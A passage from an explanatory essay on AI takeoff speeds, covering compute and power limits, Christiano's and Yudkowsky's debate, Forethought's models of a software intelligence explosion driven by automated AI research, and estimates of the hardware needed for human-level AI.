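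Power is a limit because a modern AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws about a kilowatt, so a million chips need about a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Capital is also a limit. A company can multiply its spending several times while AI is a small part of the economy, but each further multiplication takes a larger share of the money investors have available. Once that share stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy gets bigger.

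If computing power sets the pace, these limits should slow AI progress and make it easier to foresee. Companies announce large data centres well before they finish them, and the buildings often open in stages. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have well over a million chips running by the end of the year. Epoch AI thought this total probably mixed older chips with the newest ones, so such announcements are only a rough guide to capacity. They are even less reliable for predicting what AI will be able to do, because observers who know how much compute is coming still don't know how much a given capability needs.

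### Christiano's argument that a worse version comes first

Forecasts like Davidson's assume that capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument for expecting this. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so somebody usually builds it first. A somewhat worse version of extremely powerful AI would still transform the world.

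The critic of the overhang argument made a similar point in 2019 about weaker predecessors. Christiano's argument goes further, because the predecessor has to be useful enough for people to notice it and respond. His argument fits the compute view well, though it isn't specifically about hardware, because a developer who lacks an efficient method can often get a worse result early by using an inefficient method on more chips.

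Christiano turned this into a prediction about world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expected output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even that would be fast growth, about 19 percent a year, though more gradual than the alternative. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a sudden transition about a one-in-three chance.

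His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that the transition will be abrupt. In an online discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have even 10 percent of the effect. Yudkowsky thought there were many historical cases where it didn't. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, added little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength.

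They spent the most time comparing chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet only humans build power stations. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large improvement could be easy to make and still not happen for millions of years. AI companies do select for usefulness, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, somebody will probably make it.

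This is a good answer where companies can measure what they want. It is weaker for abilities nobody is testing for, and it doesn't help if the missing piece is hard to find. Yudkowsky replied that evolution at least showed that such pieces exist, since a fairly small change to an ape brain produced something far more general.

World output may also be a poor way to judge who is right. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and have no major effect on the economy until it was almost transformative. Suppose that AI produces 1 percent of world output and that its contribution grows fivefold every year, while the rest of output stays the same. If total output starts at 100, it rises to 104, 124, 224 and then 724 over the next four years. A one-year doubling begins early in the third year, before any four-year doubling is complete. Christiano's prediction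 fails even though AI has grown at a constant rate, and anyone watching only the economy would have had about two years of mild warning.

Regulation could make this worse. Astral Codex Ten says Yudkowsky expects governments to delay products such as self-driving cars, so useful early systems would barely show up in economic statistics. Testing what the systems can do would then give better early warning than those statistics.

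### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

If computing power sets the pace, leading models shouldn't keep improving while developers use less of it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seemed to be a counterexample. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on the trend of earlier GPT models.

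Epoch AI's explanation starts with the two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers refine it, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers made post-training much more productive by teaching models to reason, so a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

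In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. This is a real software gain on existing chips, but a modest one compared with the thousandfold jumps in the late-breakthrough view. With training compute growing fivefold a year, hardware would have brought a tenfold increase in about 17 months.

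OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments, since a larger model would have needed more of all three. Waiting also risked losing ground to competitors, because Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding.

Epoch AI denies that the episode shows compute has stopped mattering. Its estimate covers only the final training run. Once experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, though these figures are uncertain. The reduction in training compute was also hard to repeat. Post-training had used so little compute that developers could increase it tenfold, perhaps every four months, without adding much to the total. If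 post-training starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute, two tenfold increases make the two equal, and scaling post-training further then takes as much compute as scaling pre-training.

Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of data or suitable training tasks prevented it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a reliable estimate of its training compute would now test that prediction.

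A less well-known figure from the same analysis is harder to reconcile with the compute view. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models was growing fivefold a year, which would have meant about a 56-fold increase over the same period. Some developers trained much larger models, but these didn't clearly outperform the best of the smaller ones.

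The size of the largest training run is evidently a poor guide to capability over two or three years. Total compute, including what is used for experiments, is a better guide, and the view that computing power sets the pace is defensible if it refers to this total. That version is also harder to refute, because almost any new algorithm will have taken some experiments to find. A fair test would be whether a developer with far less total compute than its rivals could take a clear lead and keep it.

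Even if compute sets the pace, progress may not be smooth. While training runs grew slowly, companies kept building data centres, so the stock of chips grew faster than the largest runs did. Epoch AI warns that, as a result, the scaling of training compute "could come back with a vengeance". A developer could train a much larger model on chips it already had, with no advance notice other than its decision to do so.

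## The view that automated research lets software run ahead

A developer that wants faster software progress today has to hire more researchers or give them more chips. The newest of the three main views starts from the possibility that AI systems will do the research themselves. Chan and colleagues say these systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, and expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

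Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (who made the compute-centric forecasts), assumes only that ordinary improvements continue, such as better data or training that takes less compute. Once research is automated, vastly more researchers would be looking for these improvements, so this scenario, unlike Byrnes's, doesn't require anyone to find a particular missing idea.

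### The feedback loop

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can do everything its human researchers do, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The developer runs as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues think these copies could be equivalent to at least millions of top researchers if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems.

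Suppose the copies then find a way to halve the compute each copy needs. The developer can almost immediately run twice as many copies on the same chips and set them to work on the next improvement. If the copies instead find a more efficient way to train models, the developer can use it to train a more capable successor. That takes longer, but it produces better researchers as well as more of them.

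Older technologies have feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, make chip-design software run faster. But human engineers still do much of the design work, so the faster software speeds up only part of the process. If AI did all the research, each improvement in AI would speed up the whole research process.

Progress might not keep accelerating, because improvements get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model that measures research in "papers". At the start, the chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers, which take two months, double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first of these and four researchers need 4.5 months for the second. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes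 longer than the last.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2, 1.5, and about 1.1 months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists summarise this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done on the problem so far.

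Let A be software efficiency and R be cumulative research effort, with both set to 1 when AI takes over all the research. The definition then gives

A = R^r

To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). If r is 1.5, for instance, cumulative research has to grow about 1.59-fold. Each doubling starts from a larger R than the last, so it also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research. But if research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, there are twice as many researchers to do it. The length of each doubling, as a fraction of the previous one, is therefore

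2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). Software grows at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, growth accelerates if r is above 1, and it slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the last with an r of 1.5, and about 19 percent longer than the last with an r of 0.8.

These differences add up quickly. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, a figure Forethought uses for illustration.

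| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 months | 4.8 months | about 25 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.8 months | about 4 days | about 4.4 months |

Even with an r of 0.8, software would become about a thousand times as efficient, or double ten times, in only about two years. A feedback loop that is slowing down can therefore still bring enormous progress if it starts fast enough. Forethought makes the same point with an r of 0.7, at which software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought thinks this is roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from hardware and software together. But this progress would begin with AI that could already do all AI research.

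The doubling times in the bottom row can't keep shrinking at the same rate forever, because infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than five months. Real software must have some limit, so r must eventually fall below 1.

The simple formula also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which Sandberg's serial bottlenecks give good reason to doubt. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adds an exponent, p, to allow for this:

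2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if a developer suddenly doubles its number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is 0.3, so twice as many researchers would raise the pace by only about 23 percent. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but the acceleration is much weaker. With an r of 1.5, software would have to double ten times for the pace of progress to double, compared with three times under the simple formula.

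### Estimates of r

AI systems have not yet done all AI research, so researchers estimate r from human research. They compare growth in the number of people working on a problem with improvement in the algorithms. Forethought reports central estimates from Epoch AI of 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For computer vision, which Forethought considers the most relevant of these, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4.

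Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

Using averages of these central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck emerged. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

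The 1.5-year figure depends on more than r. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The simple formula would give 82 percent for their average r of about 1.4. Their figure is lower because their averages imply that doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. With the same r and starting point but a p of 0.3, a tenfold acceleration would take about six years, and software would have to become roughly a trillion times as efficient along the way.

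In another respect, their calculation is cautious, because it starts from today's pace of progress and includes no initial jump when the workforce grows from thousands to millions.

The underlying data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which could be misleading if useful ideas came from neighbouring fields. Existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, but the number of copies a developer can run depends on how efficiently each copy runs. Researchers have mostly checked this kind of model against fields that grow by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether it works for a research workforce that doubles every month. Some of the historical gains may also have come from growing supplies of compute, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

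### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen after a developer replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. They hold compute constant and assume that nobody pauses the work for safety checks. They run the simulation many times with different values for four inputs.

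| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Effect of adding researchers (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 tenfold increases | 11 tenfold increases |

Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years' worth would. For a four-month period, the estimates are about 40 percent and 10 percent.

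These are years of overall progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so in their simulation three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress at its recent rate. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to reach OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

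In a typical run of the simulation, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With the middle values, each early doubling of software takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only slightly. r also declines as software approaches its limits, and falls below 1 after software has covered about a sixth of the distance to them. But even if an eightfold speed-up lasts only a year, it produces eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall.

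The 60 percent forecast therefore depends heavily on how much faster research would go with 900 times the labour and no extra chips. Five AI researchers surveyed on this gave estimates ranging from 2 to 20 times as fast for overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden's own methods mostly suggested that software progress would be 10 to 28 times as fast, and they chose a middle value of 8 to be conservative. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires a large initial speedup, but it also requires that the limits of software be very distant and that r stay high until software gets close to them.

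The middle value for r also involves a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden start with the only measured number, Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training methods produce more capable models as well as cheaper ones, and raise it to 4 for improvements that developers make after pre-training. They then reduce it to 1.7 because the supply of chips is fixed, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse by the time AI can do all the research. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact results.

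### How long each round takes

A formula in which each doubling takes less time than the last can leave out the time developers need to train each new model. If training takes three months, developers can produce at most four new generations a year, however good the researchers are.

In the simple models, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this can't happen if each trip around the loop takes at least some fixed amount of time, because only finitely many trips fit into any finite period and each brings a finite gain. Growth can reach infinity only if the time per trip shrinks rapidly towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely.

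Growth can still be extremely fast, because each generation may bring a larger improvement than the one before. In an invented example, each generation takes three months, and four in a row multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Software is then about 33,000 times as efficient after a year, even though the generations did not get any shorter. Ord thinks growth of this kind should be the default expectation if the loop does produce faster-than-exponential growth.

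Developers could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method makes training 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed. Training time seems more likely to stop an explosion from happening within days than to prevent one altogether.

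### Software, chip technology and chip production

If software alone can't sustain the acceleration, AI might also improve the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a software explosion from two broader ones. In an "AI-technology" explosion, AI also takes over research at the companies that design chips and chip-making equipment. In a "full-stack" explosion, AI and robots also do all the work of producing chips, from mining raw materials to building and running factories.

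| Type of explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Rough chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50 percent | 12 tenfold increases |
| AI-technology | Many months to make new chips | 75 percent | 18 tenfold increases |
| Full-stack | Years to build new factories | 90 percent | 23 tenfold increases |

The percentages apply only if AI has automated all the relevant work and neither regulation nor conflict interferes. The room for growth in the last row includes only energy captured on Earth.

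As the loop includes more of the supply chain, acceleration becomes more likely but takes longer to start. Historically, each doubling of research on computing hardware led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar could buy, but someone still has to manufacture the improved chips. Robots that build chip factories could, in principle, also build more robots, so twice as many robots could produce at least twice as much, unless raw materials ran short.

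Forethought expects AI to automate software research first. The work is entirely digital, AI companies have plenty of data about how their own staff do it, and they can test the results quickly. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that engineers pass on to one another. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if r for software were below 1, but any sustained acceleration would have to wait for new chips, and perhaps for new factories. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a full-stack explosion begins at roughly the pace of progress in 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In another, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, before better hardware restarts the acceleration.

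### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that all such accounts assume too much growth. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders, including the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, haven't supplied it.

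One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more money and people into the research.

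This is a good objection to anyone who ignores diminishing returns, but r already includes them. The semiconductor example fits a high r. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research, or just over four doublings, so r was about 5, close to Forethought's historical figure for hardware. Counting only labour would give a lower r, because semiconductor companies also bought a great deal of equipment. Still, r can stay well above 1 even when research becomes much less productive.

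Thorstad is more persuasive about how long the growth has to last. An estimate of r describes one period of history, and rapid growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model of accelerating population growth implied that the world would have infinitely many people by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Ord's partial answer is that a model of accelerating growth can be accurate over a large range and still fail before it reaches infinity, just as an exponential curve can describe the early growth of a population that later runs out of space. Davidson and Houlden also let r fall to zero as software reaches its limits, but their estimate of those limits is largely guesswork. It relies partly on the guess that AI could learn from better material than people do, which they think might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient.

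Thorstad also warns that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the whole job runs only ten times as fast. That limit would prevent the godlike machines he has in mind, but a tenfold speed-up is still more than the eightfold speed-up at the centre of Davidson and Houlden's forecast. Chan and colleagues report that, in a 2026 model of both software and hardware research, fast enough automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

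So Thorstad makes a strong case against confidently expecting superhuman intelligence with no obvious ceiling, but a weaker one against the possibility of three years of AI progress in one year, which needs only about a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

### Felten's chess ratings

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in a 2018 blog post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, that intelligence may not grow exponentially even if software efficiency does. The playing strength of chess programs, measured in Elo rating points, rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like playing chess, Felten reasoned, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, and there would be no intelligence explosion. He thought it very plausible that machine design has similar diminishing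 returns, though he said nobody could know for sure. Thorstad cites the same pattern in Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

The straight line is partly a result of how Elo ratings work. A player with a 100-point advantage should win about 64 percent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so an 800-point advantage means odds of about 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. It isn't clear whether the rating or the odds, if either, measures a chess program's intelligence.

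The loop also doesn't require AI systems to become exponentially more intelligent. In the toy model, the researchers never get smarter, but they need less compute to run, so there are more of them. Ord points out that models like this describe an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than of intelligence. Felten agrees that chess algorithms improved exponentially, and in these models efficiency determines how many copies fit on the same chips. But chess isn't an encouraging example even by this measure, because Epoch AI estimates its r at only 0.8.

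But acceleration is less likely if the feedback loop doesn't include gains in intelligence. When Davidson and Houlden count only improvements that let AI run on less compute, they put r at about 1 to 2 and still consider acceleration fairly likely. This range doesn't include the adjustments for a fixed supply of chips that lowered their main estimate from 4 to 1.7. Reducing the range by the same proportion would give roughly 0.4 to 0.85, and progress would slow down because r would be below 1.

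Their case for acceleration therefore depends on how much more useful a smarter AI researcher is than an additional one. They assume that doubling training efficiency is as valuable as doubling the number of copies twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Chan and colleagues suspect that extra ability could be worth much more than these estimates imply, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Extra ability could also be worth much less if machine design is like chess in the way Felten suggests.

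## Whether existing hardware is already enough

A sudden jump in capability requires enough chips to run the new software, whether that software comes from a late breakthrough or from AI systems that do research. The number of chips depends on what the developer is trying to do. One human-level system might run on very little hardware, but a million of them would need a million times as much. Creating the system also takes a separate and often much larger amount of computation.

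Training a system can take far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image-recognition network that needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more, to train.

If the chips that trained a system are equally good at running it, the number of copies they can run is

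N = C / (t × f)

Here C is the training compute, t is the length of the training run in seconds, and f is the computation that each copy needs per second. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The same chips could run about 12,000 copies of a system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only one copy of a system that needs 10¹⁹. So a developer that has just created a human-level system may not be able to run many copies of it. A developer might also own enough chips to run a million copies of a system that nobody knows how to create.

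### Running one human-level system

The human brain is the only example of human-level intelligence, so researchers have long used it to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. In the 1990s, Moravec compared the retina with computer-vision programs that did a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Carlsmith gives this kind of estimate less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

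Carlsmith prefers to start from the brain's mechanisms. Signals cross the connections between nerve cells, called synapses, perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. As a check, he also calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase information.

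Joseph Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 percent. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

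When Carlsmith was writing, a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, which is no longer the company's newest AI chip, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It rented for about $3.44 an hour in 2024, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' work on algorithms. The table uses these figures to convert estimates of the brain's computing power into numbers of chips and dollar costs.

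| Computation one system needs | H100 chips per system | Rental cost per hour | Systems that 100,000 chips could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1/200 | about 2 cents | 20 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1/2 | about $1.70 | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 50 | about $170 | 2,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 500,000 | about $1.7 million | none |

At any estimate in Carlsmith's main range, a small company could rent the hardware for one human-level system, and at the middle estimate the rent is less than most workers' wages. Even if a system needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is unlikely, the largest AI companies could supply it, but a single human-level worker would then cost far too much to be useful.

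The table is somewhat optimistic, because real programs get only part of a chip's peak speed. Memory could be a bigger problem. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to rebuild the brain's anatomy at every step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of built-in memory, so holding those synapses would take 125,000 chips, even if half a chip could do the arithmetic. Designers could use cheaper, slower memory, but the chips might spend most of their time waiting for data.

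The amount of hardware needed also depends on whether the goal is to do what a brain does or to copy how it does it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for whole-brain emulation. Simulating the brain as a network of firing neurons would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 500 H100s. Including the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell would raise that to about 10²², and including the cells' chemistry as well would raise it to about 10²⁵, or five billion H100s. So the world may have had enough hardware for human-level AI for years and still be far from having enough for a very detailed emulation.

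Yudkowsky rejected the whole comparison in his reply to Cotra's forecast. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is very little help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

This is a good objection to using the brain to predict what the first human-level AI will need. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person with a tiny fraction of the brain's computation, and an early AI system could easily be a thousand times less efficient than a brain at something else. But Carlsmith says his methods don't reveal the minimum computation needed, and are only evidence that a certain amount would be enough for somebody who had the right program. Yudkowsky's objection leaves that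 claim mostly intact, but the claim doesn't indicate how hard the program is to find.

### Running millions of AI researchers

For the number of systems that a developer could run, there is a more direct method, which is to start from the AI that developers run now. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough running compute to produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues treat 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day:

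10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers. The estimate has a margin of error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

They make a large assumption in supposing that expert-level AI will take about as much computation to run as today's systems. The 500,000-token figure measures how much the models wrote in a working day, which may be quite different from how much they would have to write to do a top researcher's work. Today's models can't do all of that work, however much they write. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. A system that succeeded might have to think for much longer, or be a much larger model that needs more computation for every token.

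The estimate of 20 million AI researchers implies that each needs very little computation compared with a brain. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters would need 10¹⁷ FLOP for a day's work of 500,000 tokens. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does that much computation in 100 seconds. If an AI researcher needed as much computation as a brain does in eight hours, the same chips could run only about 70,000 researchers. AI may need far less computation than a brain, as Yudkowsky's objection suggests, but the comparison is still a reason to be cautious about the higher estimates.

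Another reason for caution is that reasoning systems use a lot of compute to run. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 88 percent when it used 172 times as much compute per puzzle. If the first expert-level AI researcher only just reaches that level, it may also need a lot of compute for each task.

Suppose an AI researcher needs 1,000 times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assume. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a day's work would cost $5,000 instead of $5, and few customers would want to pay for it. OpenAI could then run only 20,000 AI researchers, but that is still several times as many researchers as a leading company employs. Chan and colleagues' middle estimate would have to be about 10,000 times too high before the number fell to 2,000, roughly the size of the existing human workforce. Their claim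 of millions could easily be wrong, but a claim of thousands looks fairly safe, provided somebody has created a system that can do the job.

An expensive first system would probably not stay expensive for long. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of getting a language model to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, though some of this came from better hardware. At those rates, the price would fall a thousandfold in one to just over three years. High running costs could therefore make millions of AI researchers arrive gradually, over a year or more, instead of suddenly.

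A developer would also have to take the chips away from other uses. Chan and colleagues count all the compute that OpenAI could use to run models, and much of that now serves paying customers. OpenAI has already begun to shift some of its research compute towards AI workers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on how large that share now is.

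### Creating the first one

The brain also gives a rough estimate of the computation needed for training. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, their brain has done 10²⁴ FLOP, and Carlsmith's main range gives 10²² to 10²⁶. The largest training runs have probably passed even the top of that range, so by this measure developers already have enough hardware to train a human-level system.

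But GPT-4 took about 20 times as much training compute as the middle figure, and it could not do everything that a 30-year-old can. One explanation is that developers don't know how to make a model learn as efficiently as a brain does, in which case they need better software. Another is that a lifetime is the wrong comparison, because a child's brain begins with a design that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. If developers had to repeat all of evolution's work, they would need something like Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is far out of reach. Comparisons with biology alone therefore leave the compute requirement uncertain by a factor of more than a billion billion.

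Researchers can get better evidence by taking tasks that computers have already learned to do and testing how much less hardware would have been enough with later software. If far less would usually have been enough, then hardware tends to be ready before software, and today's hardware may already be enough for human-level AI.

### Chess programs on old computers

Chess is the favourite example because ratings make it possible to compare programs from different decades. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes the 1997 machine as a triumph of brute-force computing power, with 32 processors working in parallel. The machine also had 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. Six years later, a program called Deep Junior drew a match with Kasparov on ordinary processors. By a widely repeated estimate, it ran about 15 billion instructions per second, a hundredth as many as Deep Blue.

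*Measuring hardware overhang*, by the astronomer Michael Hippke, tested a more modern program, Stockfish 8. Hippke used a modern computer to play 10,000 games between Stockfish, slower versions of it and several older programs. He slowed Stockfish down by limiting the number of positions it could examine, then used old speed tests to work out which historical processors could have examined that many. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at about 68 million instructions per second. A 486 from 1994 could manage about 70 million, though Hippke didn't run Stockfish on one.

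Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, reports that Stockfish still had a rating of about 3,000 when run at the speed of an ordinary 1997 desktop computer. That is about 150 points above Kasparov's rating, and a player with that advantage should score about 70 percent. A home computer running Stockfish could therefore have beaten Kasparov in 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer to do it. Hippke puts the overhang at roughly ten years of hardware progress, or between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power. He expects future algorithms to make similarly better use of today's hardware.

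The test has some weaknesses. Hippke left memory unchanged, though a real computer from 1994 had far less. The overhang also shrinks on the slowest machines, where no program can do much. He suggests that advanced AI might depend on a kind of chip that doesn't exist yet, in which case the enormous stock of older chips would be useless for running it.

A more basic problem is that the test measures only what it takes to run a good chess program. Stockfish's developers improved it by playing enormous numbers of test games on modern computers. Somebody with a 486 in 1994 could have used the finished program but could hardly have developed it. Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* raises a related problem. Programmers design chess software for the computers they have, so some apparent improvements in software may be adaptations to faster machines.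 Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for experiments to separate the two, though he acknowledged that chess isn't the most relevant example for future AI.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that between 1984 and 2018 the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. By Hippke's measure, chess had a large hardware overhang for much of that time. This didn't lead to a sudden leap in playing strength, because programmers found the software improvements one by one.

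### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

Chess programs like Stockfish 8 don't learn from data as language models do, so GPT-2 is a more relevant example. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Cunningham and colleagues state that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. However, they define algorithmic efficiency in terms of training compute, not time, and they don't explain where the figure comes from. Training time is a good substitute for compute only if the hardware stays the same, because faster chips, or more of them, also save time.

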